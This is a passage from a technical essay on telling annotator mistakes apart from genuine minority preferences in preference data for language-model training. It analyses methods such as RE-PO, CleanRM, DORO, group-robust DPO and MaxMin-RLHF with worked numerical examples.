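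An annotator may accept a reason without having a settled preference. People can invent a reason for an arbitrary choice and still find it convincing a month later. Annotators may also recognise their own writing, even without names attached, and defend it.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how recognisable individual annotators are. The researchers trained classifiers on half of the VariErr items to tell which of the four annotators had written a label and its reason, and tested them on the other half. After the researchers reduced the influence of the item's content, the classifiers identified the right annotator from a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Averaging 50 annotations by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4%.

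The classifier must have relied partly on writing style, since the annotators differed in how long their reasons were and how often they used words like "might". But one annotator also chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" more often. Lasting differences between annotators that are hard to see in one annotation are therefore easy to see in fifty. A developer who wants to know whether Ben has a standing preference should look at his whole record, not just the loan pair.

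### Criteria that someone can check

Some labels conflict with a fact or an explicit instruction. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to reschedule something for 10 AM, where one response does so and the other changes the time to 2 PM. An annotator who chose the second almost certainly slipped, and we can tell this without asking them. Programs can check many such instructions, as well as arithmetic and code, and people can check facts. The accountant's label would pass this check, because anyone who looked up the tax rule would find that she was right and her nine colleagues were wrong.

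*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) rates each response as good, normal or bad, and distinguishes two kinds of conflict between labels. It removes a pair as logically inconsistent if the chosen response has a lower rating than the rejected one. If one annotator rates the two responses good and normal while another rates them good and bad, it treats this as legitimate disagreement, since both annotators still rank the same response first.

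This second category is too narrow here because it covers only differences in degree. Ana and Ben rank the responses in opposite orders, so they fit neither category.

Removing the inconsistent pairs affected less than 0.1% of the samples, but this figure doesn't measure the error rate. For the general-purpose data, GPT-4o supplied the ratings, and people corrected them only where an answer was verifiable. A conflict between a person's choice and GPT-4o's rating isn't a logical contradiction. There are also only three rating levels, so two responses often share one, and the check can't detect a reversed label when they do.

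A stricter version would take both judgements from one person. If Ben scores the short response 7 and the long one 4 but marks the long one as better, at least one of the entries is wrong. A similar test uses three responses to one prompt, since someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted themselves. An annotator with a definite ranking and a slip rate e produces such a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 4.8% at a slip rate of 5% and 17.7% at 23%. Picking at random produces one 25% of the time. Minority preferences don't create cycles, so this test would not count Ben's preference for long answers as an error.

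### Scoring the annotators

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, do this while training the language model, with a method they first called RPO and later RE-PO. It assumes that each pair has one true collective preference, and gives each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability that their label matches it. Training then alternates between two steps:

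1. Estimate the probability w that each label is correct. If the model gives the label a probability q, then w = qη_k / [qη_k + (1 − q)(1 − η_k)].
2. Train the model on each pair as if a fraction w of the label favoured the chosen response and 1 − w favoured the other one. Set each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels.

The running example shows how this affects a consistent dissenter. Suppose that each annotator labels many length pairs, everyone starts with a reliability of 0.9 and the model starts undecided. In the first few rounds, the model learns to favour short responses because most labels do. Labels for long responses then look less likely to be correct, so the reliability of the people who gave them falls, and the model moves further towards short responses. Repeating the two steps gives a probability of about 0.96 for short responses and a reliability of about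 0.99 for Ana and about 0.01 for Ben.

A loss like Hölder-DPO's would ignore Ben's labels for long responses, but RE-PO, with w close to zero, counts each one almost entirely as a vote for the short response. This would be useful if Ben had mixed up the two buttons, but if he prefers long responses, it is worse than deleting his labels.

Cao and colleagues prove that the algorithm's reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model already matches the collective preference. But they define reliability as agreement with the collective preference, so the algorithm is working as intended when it rates a person who always disagrees with that preference as unreliable. To test the estimates, they took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and randomly flipped different shares of the labels in copies of one dataset. The estimates were close to the true values, but the test included nobody with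 a different preference.

Cao and colleagues didn't use annotators' identities in their main experiments because the datasets didn't include them. They treated all the labels as coming from one virtual annotator. They call this a reasonable simplification because a group of annotators has an average reliability. In the divided population that average is 77%, which hides the difference between Ana and Ben.

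With one annotator, RE-PO is another loss that treats labels according to their probability, because the log-odds of w are the margin g plus the log-odds of η, a constant shared by all labels. At η = 0.9, a label counts as more likely wrong than right once its margin falls below −2.2. If η stays fixed, the model learns the same split from a contested pair as it would under rDPO with ε = 1 − η, so a 70/30 split becomes 75/25 when η = 0.9.

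It is also unclear how much detecting wrong labels contributed to the results. On Mistral-7B, the method raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% when reliability started at 0.9, but only to about 31% at the other three starting values. The experiments used β = 0.01, so a margin of −2.2 requires the log-probabilities of the two responses to move apart by 220 relative to the reference model. If few pairs reached that margin, the method mostly behaved like cDPO, which smooths every label by the same amount.

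The first version of the paper lists differing values alongside mistakes as a source of noise, and describes structured disagreements as "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm seeking a single preference model. The abstract of *RE-PO*, as published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, no longer mentions pluralism. It attributes noise to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise, and adversarial or low-effort feedback. The method still estimates whether each label is correct, and the data still contain minority preferences that the abstract leaves out.

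Including expertise in that list doesn't protect experts either. If the accountant has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives her label on the tax pair a probability of 5%, w is 0.32, so about two thirds of her label counts toward the response with the wrong rule.

### A preference as well as an error rate

To tell mislabels from disagreement, a model can estimate both a preference and an error rate for each annotator, but the data must include pairs on which different combinations of the two predict different labels. Pairs that only compare a long response with a short one are not enough, because an annotator who prefers long responses and errs 5% of the time chooses the long one as often as an annotator who prefers short responses and errs 95% of the time.

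Suppose half of Ben's labels are on length pairs and half are on pairs where one response contains an arithmetic error. He agrees with the majority on 5% of the length pairs and 95% of the arithmetic pairs. A single reliability score averages these to 50%. At η = 0.5, w equals the model's own probability, so none of his labels affects training, not even the arithmetic labels, which are nearly all right. A developer who modeled his error rate and his preferences separately could estimate a 5% error rate from the arithmetic pairs and then infer from the length pairs that he likes long responses. About 20 arithmetic pairs would be enough to distinguish him from someone who clicks at random.

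*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) separates disagreement from unreliability by representing a label as a set of beliefs plus some uncommitted weight. Low reliability or low confidence moves weight from the beliefs to the uncommitted part. If two annotators with reliability 0.9 disagree about a pair, combining their labels gives 47% belief in each response and leaves 5% uncommitted. If both have reliability 0.5, each response gets 33%, with 33% uncommitted. Both results predict an even split, but only the first represents the split as well established.

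This helps only if the reliability scores are fair to dissenters. Vasilakes and colleagues mention agreement with other annotators as a simple measure, but Ben would score poorly on it. How often he agrees with himself on repeated items would be a better measure here. In simulations with ten annotators, their method recovered the true distribution of labels better than voting did, but they know of no real dataset that records disagreement, reliability and confidence together.

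Chen and colleagues instead train a separate model for each annotator. Each model learns to prefer its annotator's answer to another annotator's without treating the other answer as wrong. This preserves minority views, but each model also learns its annotator's mistakes because the method doesn't identify them. It also requires hundreds of labels with reasons from each annotator.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

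If a dataset has only one anonymous label per pair, a model trained on other data with several labels per pair might still predict from the text which pairs people would disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* tests two distributional reward models of this kind.

The first model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues divide the resulting distribution of the difference between two responses' rewards into ranges. A difference within half a point is a tie, one of up to 1.5 points is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the share of annotators who gave it. A pair looks contested if the two means are close compared with the standard deviations.

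The second model, used only on HelpSteer2, predicts the distribution of annotators' scores for a response on the five-point scale. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks. A response counts as divisive if the model gives substantial probability to both the lowest and the highest score.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model separated contested pairs, where people had significant preferences for different responses, from pairs on which people agreed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

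| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a single score per response | 0.400–0.494 | 0.481–0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and standard deviation, new training method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted spread over five scores | – | 0.648 |

Ordinary reward models do slightly worse than guessing at identifying contested pairs, because they tend to predict a larger difference between responses when people disagree. This is a problem for methods that treat a small predicted difference as a sign of disagreement.

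Even the better models are far too inaccurate to identify individual contested pairs. Suppose that 15% of pairs are contested, roughly as in HelpSteer2, and that the disagreement scores of contested and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width. If a developer flagged the 15% of pairs that the model with an AUROC of 0.648 scored highest, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be contested. The same calculation gives about 19% for the model with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, where 11% of pairs are contested.

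The highest scores may be more informative. Zhang and colleagues scored the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for divisiveness and read the 50 that scored highest. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. The researchers don't report how common these features are among ordinary prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the scores helped to find them.

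Even a model with a perfect score on this test would predict only whether people disagree. It could not distinguish a confusing pair that people often mislabel from one that divides them over values. Such models are therefore best used to choose pairs for further labelling, where a flagged set that is 27% contested has nearly twice the share expected from picking at random.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that its model, which predicts a distribution over scores from 1 to 9, can capture disagreement between annotators as a distribution with two peaks. But if 77% of labels favour the short response, the model can fit them by always giving that response a 5 and giving the long one a 1 with probability 0.77 and a 9 with probability 0.23. It can fit them equally well by always giving the long response a 5 and giving the short one a 9 with probability 0.77 and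 a 1 with probability 0.23. Careless annotators who all prefer the short response could produce the same labels, so two peaks don't show that there are two groups of people.

### Sorting labels without asking anyone

Some methods try to separate types of noise using only the labels and the model. *wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reversed labels from ambiguous comparisons, in which the two responses are nearly equal. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses the few labels in each batch whose reversal would lower the loss most. It then limits the influence of the labels that still have the highest losses, which is meant to deal with ambiguous comparisons.

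The gain from reversing a label with margin g is log σ(−g) − log σ(g), which simplifies to −g. The method therefore reverses the labels with the most negative margins. Suppose three labels in a batch of 64 have margins of −4, −3.5 and −1, the rest have positive margins, and the method may reverse at most 2% of the batch. It would reverse the first label by 96% and the second by 32%, and leave the third unchanged.

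The second step also selects by margin. A pair with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69, while one with a margin of −4 has a loss of 4.02, so the highest losses in a batch usually belong to labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, not to close comparisons. The method's two types of noise are therefore largely two ranges of the same quantity. Ben's label could be classed as either type, depending on how strongly the model predicts that people like short responses. Liu and colleagues report that wDPO improves alignment on safety data, most clearly after they flip labels themselves, but tests with flipped labels can't show whether it handles disagreement correctly.

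Semi-DPO, a method for image generators, accounts more fully for the causes of disagreement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, point out that people judge an image by its beauty, detail and fit with the prompt, but a dataset records only one overall choice. An image that is more beautiful than the other but fits the prompt less well can therefore get either label. Their method treats pairs without such conflicts as clean, trains a model on them, and uses that model to replace the labels on the conflicting pairs.

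If a clean pair is one where the same image wins on every criterion, any positive weights on beauty and fit predict the same winner, so the clean pairs can't teach the model how to trade one against the other. On the conflicting pairs, the method then replaces a person's actual trade-off with one that nobody expressed. The reported results are strong and required no extra annotation, but they don't show that the replaced labels were wrong.

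### Who decides what is clean

Pan and colleagues accept that noisy feedback alone doesn't determine how often each kind of response is mislabeled. CleanRM therefore also uses a small set of clean labels, 5% of the training data in their experiments. Each response has a rating r of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and CleanRM estimates two error rates for it. μ is the chance that the response is rated bad if it is good, and ν is the chance that it is rated good if it is bad. CleanRM corrects the rating to (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν) and adjusts the error rates until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ratings of similar responses. It then trains a reward model on a loss that uses these rates the way rDPO uses ε.

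The method predicted the original ratings better than 20 alternatives on each of three datasets. On HelpSteer it explained 34% of the variance in those ratings, compared with 29% for the best alternative and 10% for a version of CleanRM with a single error rate for all responses. But Pan and colleagues had created the noise themselves by flipping some of the original ratings according to a reward model's predictions, and they counted all the ratings they hadn't flipped as clean.

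In a real project, somebody has to choose the clean labels, and that choice affects whose preferences count as noise. In one of the paper's examples, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues say that neither quality is always more important, yet they suppose that the "true preference" favours practical help, so annotators who value reassurance contribute noise. If the clean labels favoured empathy instead, the annotators who value practical help would be the noisy ones.

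Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. If repeated annotation means a majority vote among five people, the majority would favour the short response on 92% of the length pairs, in both the divided and the careless population. The ordinary labels favour it only 77% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 18%. The true rate in the divided population is 5%, so the clean set would make a minority preference look like error. Experts would help with tax rules, but on length they would only add their own preferences.

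A better clean label is one that the annotator who gave it confirms on a second careful reading. In the divided population, about 20% of confirmed labels would favour long responses, compared with about 8% in the careless population. This standard also lets annotators decide about their own labels. The clean set has to include the same kinds of people as the full dataset and be large enough to represent them. In 500 clean labels, a 20% minority contributes about 100, but a 2% minority contributes about 10, too few to estimate an error rate for each kind of response.

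### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no new labels and to pay for others only if they could change how the developer treats dissent. The next table lists the extra work each check needs for 10,000 labels from the divided population, in the order I expect to be cheapest for most projects.

| Check | Extra work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look for broken constraints, factual errors and contradictions | Programs and some fact-checking | Questions with no checkable answer |
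| Compare each annotator's choices across similar pairs | None, if the data include identities | Whether a lasting pattern is a preference or a misreading |
| Repeat a random sample of labels | 500 labels | Misreadings that people repeat |
| Ask the authors of dissenting labels again, with reasons | 2,300 labels and reasons | Slips that agree with the majority |
| Have a colleague compare the confirmed reasons with the guideline | About 1,800 judgements | Misreadings that colleagues share |

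With the 500 repeated labels, the developer could estimate a 5% slip rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. If the slip rate is close to the share of dissenting labels, as in the careless population, the developer can skip the remaining checks and follow the majority. If it is much lower, most of the dissent is consistent, and the remaining checks are worth running because they separate preferences from misreadings.

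When developers ask annotators about their dissenting labels, they should also ask about a similar number of ordinary ones. Otherwise annotators may guess that a repeated question means they got it wrong, and change an answer they believed in. Adding the ordinary labels roughly doubles the number of questions in the fourth check.

The original annotators of a published dataset usually can't be contacted. A developer can have new annotators each label a sample twice to estimate how often similar annotators make mistakes and how often they disagree. The developer can use these estimates to correct the overall preference shares, but has little basis for deleting particular labels because the estimates don't show whether an original annotator chose a given response by mistake.

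## Training objectives that tolerate errors and keep minority preferences

A noise-robust loss gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. An objective that protects badly served groups gives such labels more weight, because the model assigns low probability to the labels of groups it serves badly. If the data don't record who gave each label, both kinds of training act on the same labels, one lowering their weight and the other raising it. In the divided population, with its 20% minority and 5% slip rate, these labels are the 23 in every 100 that favour the long response, of which 19 reflect the annotator's preference and 4 are slips.

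### Worst-case training and mislabels

Researchers had already run into this conflict in classification. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied how to protect groups when nobody knows who belongs to them. If the smallest group makes up a fraction α of the data, a developer can minimise the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. No group can have a higher average loss than these examples, so keeping their average low protects every group.

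On real data, this worst-case training was unstable and sometimes did worse than ordinary training. To find out why, Zhai and colleagues took 5,049 records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend and removed the 1,000 that an ordinary model fitted worst. Worst-case training then became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, it did much worse, while ordinary training did only slightly worse.

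Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies worst-case training to the rest. The next table gives the lowest accuracy on any predefined group, such as a demographic group.

| Training | Reoffending | Hair colour in photos | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| Worst-case | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

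DORO improved on worst-case training on all three datasets, but it still needed group labels for validation. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by accuracy on the worst-performing group in a validation set. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

The settings matter even more for preferences. On the length pairs, with α at 20% and nothing discarded, worst-case training gives the short response a probability of 0.5. With DORO, the probability stays at 0.5 until ε passes about 14%, then rises to 0.81 at ε = 20% and 1 at ε = 23%, where DORO discards every label for the long response. The divided and careless populations produce the same labels, so the developer's choice of ε determines whether training keeps the minority's preferences. Even when ε is set to the divided population's true error rate of 5%, about four in five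 of the discarded labels are real preferences.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) supports the combination with a proof. It treats corruption of the training data and later changes in the population as separate problems, and proves that its algorithm estimates the worst-case loss to within an error proportional to √ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Cutting the corruption from 4% to 1% would therefore halve the error bound. The proof is limited to linear models and to population changes that move data points a limited distance on average, so it does not directly cover a language model with a hidden minority among its users. It also allows the corrupted examples to be anything, so a group that makes up less than ε of the data could count as corruption.

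Other recent methods use a small trusted dataset to set the weights of training examples. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the trusted data have correct labels and record each example's group. Flipping up to 40% of the labels in the rest of the training data barely reduced accuracy on the worst-performing group, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the trusted set.

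Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, consider a harder case, where mislabels are concentrated in the minority groups. They found that correcting labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours works much less well there. Their method, POTER, matches training examples to trusted examples with the same label so that the total visual difference between them is as small as possible. It gives an example less weight if counting it more would increase that total. A land bird mislabelled as a waterbird loses weight because it looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, while a real waterbird photographed on land gains weight.

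This works because the photograph shows which bird it is. In a preference pair, a slip by Ana and a deliberate choice by Ben can look identical, so POTER would have to give both the same weight. Adapting it to preferences would require both a trusted set and information about the annotators.

### Four objectives for the same people

The next table shows four objectives applied to the divided population. The first three models get no information about who is asking. The last two columns show how often each group gets the length it prefers, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write either response.

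| Objective | Probability of preferring the short response | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.77 | almost always | almost never |
| Majority-seeking robust loss | 1 | always | never |
| Worst-group loss | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| DPO, told the annotator's group | 0.95 for the majority, 0.05 for the minority | almost always | almost always |

The worst-group objective settles at 0.5 because both groups then have the same average loss, and moving in either direction would lower one group's loss but raise the other's. The size of the minority makes no difference, so a 2% minority would also produce a tie. On these pairs, protecting the minority reduces the share of satisfied users from 80% to 50%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the kind of question, and for answer length it seems not to be.

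Giving the model each annotator's group as an input removes the conflict. Each group's labels now favour its own choice 95% of the time, and correcting for a 5% error rate with rDPO raises the learned preference to 100%. The correction removes only mistakes, because all the dissenting labels within each group are mistakes. Users benefit only if the model also receives their group when it answers them.

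Developers rarely know people's preferences in advance, but they may know something related to them, such as age. Suppose half of the annotators are under 40, and that 5% of the younger annotators and 35% of the older ones prefer long responses, which again makes 20% overall. If annotators mislabel 5% of the time, the short response gets 90.5% of the younger group's labels and 63.5% of the older group's. Correcting each figure for a 5% error rate recovers the true shares who prefer short responses, 95% and 65%. If the developer instead treats all 23% of labels favoring the long response as errors and applies that rate within each age group, the estimated share who prefer short responses rises to 100% among younger annotators and 75% among older ones.

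Error rates should be estimated within a context, meaning from the same kind of person answering the same kind of question, because disagreement between contexts includes differences of preference, and a correction based on it would remove those too. The most direct way to estimate them is to ask the same people the same questions again. Error rates may also vary between groups. If older annotators found the form harder to use, a single rate would correct their labels too little and younger annotators' labels too much.

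### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combine both ideas. They add the annotator's group to the prompt and minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest. Each group g has N_g of the N labels and a weight α_g, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group with probability proportional to its size, and pick one of its preference pairs.
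2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss · N/N_g), where η sets how fast the weights change.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on that pair, with the gradient multiplied by α_g · N/N_g.

Dividing by N_g stops large groups from dominating just because the algorithm picks them more often. The growing weights then direct training towards groups whose losses have been high so far.

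The weights matter when groups compete for the same parameters. If the model could fit every group separately, naming the group in the prompt would be enough. The simulations used 300 pairs and two groups, one of which was four times as large as the other in some tests. The robust version of DPO had the lowest loss on the worse-served group. When the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's labels more weight did nearly as well. A robust version of IPO was less reliable. In one setting where the groups had opposed tastes, it overfitted and chose worse responses than ordinary IPO.

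Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The robust version of IPO did better than ordinary IPO in the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between countries. It gave the most weight to the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions, but a group can be badly served for reasons other than its size. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that those two groups' answers were already difficult for the original model.

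This experiment protects the preferences of countries but not those of minorities within them. It used each country's most common answer to a question as the preferred response, so an answer chosen by 51% of respondents produced the same training data as one chosen by 99%.

The bigger danger with noisy data is that a group can have a high loss because its labels are careless. Suppose that 5% of annotators click at random and the developer records them as a group, perhaps because they work for the same contractor. Everyone else prefers short responses but chooses the longer one by mistake 5% of the time. If the model has no information about who is asking, the random clickers' loss is lowest when the model gives the short response a probability of 0.5, and at any higher probability their loss exceeds everyone else's. The worst-group objective is therefore minimized at 0.5, and the model learns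 no preference for short responses even though 95% of annotators prefer them.

Naming the group in the prompt helps because the model can then learn to predict a tie for the random clickers alone. But the random clickers' average loss can never fall below 0.69, while the other groups' losses can fall to 0.20. At those losses, with η = 0.01, the random clickers' weight would grow to about 140 times that of another group after 1,000 steps, and most of the training would go towards fitting random clicks.

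One remedy is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model could achieve on that group's labels. In the version without group names, minimising the larger of these excess losses gives the short response a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. For the real minority with a 5% slip rate, the result is still 0.5, so the adjustment reduces only the careless group's influence. This method requires an estimate of each group's error rate, which is another reason to collect repeated labels within groups.

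Small groups create a similar problem. The factor N/N_g is 100 for a group with 1% of the labels and 1.25 for one with 80%, so at equal group weights, one labeling error in the small group counts as much as 80 in the large one. The convergence bound also grows with N/N_g for the smallest group, so reaching the same bound takes 20 times as many steps when that group has 1% of the labels as when it has 20%.

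### Finding groups that nobody recorded

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from the labels, if the data show which labels came from the same person. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with a reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that gives their labels the highest combined probability. It then retrains each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, it trains the language model by reinforcement learning, at each step improving the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest.

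The researchers first tested a single reward model. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences, and varied how many users came from each. The last column is calculated from the others, with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average of the two groups | Average weighted by size |
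|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. A developer testing on data with the same mix as the training data would have measured 68.9% accuracy, slightly higher than with equal groups.

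Chakraborty and colleagues then tested their method on GPT-2 with film reviews. They simulated annotators, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max–min method produced short, positive ones. These groups were easy to reconcile because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment. Ana and Ben want opposite things, so the best single answer for them is probably one of medium length.

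In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, the algorithm assigned all 60 simulated training users to the correct group after four rounds. On one of three pairs of preferences, the max–min model beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. Models trained with a single reward model won 56% and 52% when the reward data came equally from both groups, and 55% and 45% when the ratio was 10:1. The equal mix is the fairer comparison because the max–min method seems to have learned from an equal mix too. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The two groups were the same size and the algorithm was given the number of groups, so the test doesn't show whether it could find a small group.

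The number of labels per person matters more than the total. If everyone labels a single length pair, the clustering can put all 77 short labels in one group and all 23 long labels in the other. It then treats every slip as a preference, which is the opposite of a robust loss's error, and finds a 23% minority in both the divided population and the careless one, which has no minority. If each person instead labels several pairs, the developer can group people by what they chose most often. With three labels each, 20% of annotators mostly choose long responses in the divided population and 13% in the careless one. With eleven labels each, the shares are 20% and 2%.

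Collecting more labels won't show why a group exists. If the algorithm is set to find three groups, the third may consist of random clickers, and Ben's consistent misreading of the guideline would look like a separate group. The arithmetic pairs described earlier would identify the random clickers but not the people who misread the guideline.

Choosing the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's Bradley–Terry model doesn't change the choices it predicts, but it can make another group appear worse off. The developer has to set a common zero point, for example by shifting each group's rewards so that the reference model's responses average zero. Even then, a group whose labels are more consistent will tend to have rewards farther from zero, whether or not its members care more.

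PA-RLHF, a simpler method, also sorts annotators into clusters and trains one reward model for each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested it on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. They split the raters into three clusters based on the average content and length of the responses each had preferred.

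| Group | Single reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging preferences lets majorities dominate even without noise. However, all three simulated groups had 20 raters, so none was a majority. The data also contained noise, since raters followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time. The single reward model did worse than guessing, so some of the 21-point improvement may reflect a weak baseline.

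The test set was also small. Holding out a quarter of the raters would have left about 80 test comparisons per group, giving a standard error of more than five points, so the narrower gap is hard to distinguish from chance. The clusters only partly matched the true groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Gopinadh and colleagues trained reward models but no language model, and they present the study as a diagnosis in a controlled setting. It supports the modest conclusion that separate reward models can help when groups want different things.

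### Different views within a group

People in the same recorded group may still disagree, as the older annotators did about length. Li and colleagues, whose method predicts a list of beliefs for each question, show how much a group label leaves out. They split the information that a person's belief gives about their choice into the part that the group label also provides and the part that remains within groups. In the example with two age groups, age provides only about 16% of the information that each annotator's preferred length would provide.

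Their method divides the credit for each answer between beliefs according to how likely each belief is to have produced it. Given a list of the correct beliefs, it would assign 83% of a label favoring the long response in the divided population to people who prefer long responses, and 17% to people who prefer short ones but chose the long one by mistake. A robust loss would ignore the label, and a clustering method might put all of it in one group, so dividing it seems more sensible, though this depends on getting the list right.

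Li and colleagues tested several methods on ratings of how safe conversations are, without giving the model group labels when it made predictions. Their measure of mismatch is zero for a perfect prediction. For the worst-predicted group, the mismatch was 0.078 with their method and 0.098 with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that used annotators' group labels did worse, with a mismatch of 0.147, perhaps because dividing the data left too few ratings in each group. On a survey of opinions, using group labels in the same way helped slightly.

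Rare beliefs are harder to find because the model seldom generates them, so during training it is given a sample of real answers before generating some of the lists. A belief held by 2% of people would appear at least once in a sample of 50 answers 64% of the time, though a single answer might still look like a mistake.

### Learning each person's preferences

A developer can learn each person's preferences instead of using groups. Li and colleagues mention two methods, VPL and PAL, that infer a user's preferences from that user's comparisons. Personalised training can in principle preserve a preference held by only one person, and it is well suited to preferences about answer length.

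However, a slip can become part of someone's profile. In the divided population, choosing the long response a second time makes a real preference 99% likely, as it did when annotators labelled the same pair twice. If only 2% of people preferred long responses, the chance would be 28% after one such choice, 88% after two and 99% after three. Rarer preferences therefore need more evidence, and the calculation requires the slip rate and the share of people who hold the preference. RE-PO also keeps a record for each annotator, but uses it to discount Ben's labels instead of learning what he likes.

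The model has no record of a new user's choices, so it could start from the majority's preference and adjust its answers as the user makes choices. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization* trains a reward model for each country, which offers a starting point between the majority's preference and the individual's, but a country's average can be wrong for many of the people who live there.

### Soft labels and fuzzy votes

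If several people label each pair, the developer can train on their split instead of a majority vote. The loss has the same form as cDPO's, but the share of annotators who chose the less popular response replaces the fixed ε. In the divided population, these soft labels give the short response a probability of 0.77, while the five-person majority votes considered earlier would give it 0.92. Soft labels don't require annotators' identities, but they preserve only how many people disagreed, not who they were or why. The split therefore still includes slips, and the model still can't give Ben a longer answer than Ana.

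*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) builds soft labels from graded judgements. For example, "A is slightly better" becomes a fuzzy number with a lower bound of 0.6, a central value of 0.7 and an upper bound of 0.8. The method finds a consensus that is insensitive to outliers, ranks the annotators by how close they are to it, and takes a weighted average of their judgements. It does this separately for criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more weight to criteria on which annotators agree. The final average becomes the soft label.

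The researchers say that this balances majority and minority views, but the weights in their formula favour the majority. With four annotators, the two in the middle of the ranking get 43% each, and the first and last get 7% each. Suppose three annotators think the short response is clearly better and one thinks the long response is. A simple average of their central values gives 0.70, while the formula gives 0.84, because the dissenter ranks last. With five annotators and one dissenter, the dissenter's weight falls to 4%.

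If the four annotators split evenly, with two clearly preferring each response, and the consensus is halfway between the two pairs, all four are equally close to it. The soft label could then be 0.21, 0.50 or 0.79, depending only on how the software orders the tied annotators.

On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the trained model chose the preferred response 90% of the time, compared with 79.5% for DPO on majority votes. It also more reliably gave contested pairs probabilities closer to one half than it gave agreed pairs, with an AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.75. Both improvements are useful, but neither shows that the model learned what the minority wanted.

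The measure meant to test this is one minus the average distance between the model's probability and 0.5 on contested pairs. FGD-Align scored 0.921, DPO scored 0.900, and the model before any preference training scored 0.920. A model that always answered 0.5 would score a perfect 1 without having learned anything, while one that correctly learned a 77/23 split would score only 0.73.

Pan and colleagues also found that their model gave more varied responses to contested prompts than the original model or the DPO model did. That could help an Overton-pluralistic system if the responses include the answers the minority prefers and don't differ only in wording.

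### How small a group can be

The methods need different data and can preserve different groups. The sizes below are rough guides for cases like the length pairs.

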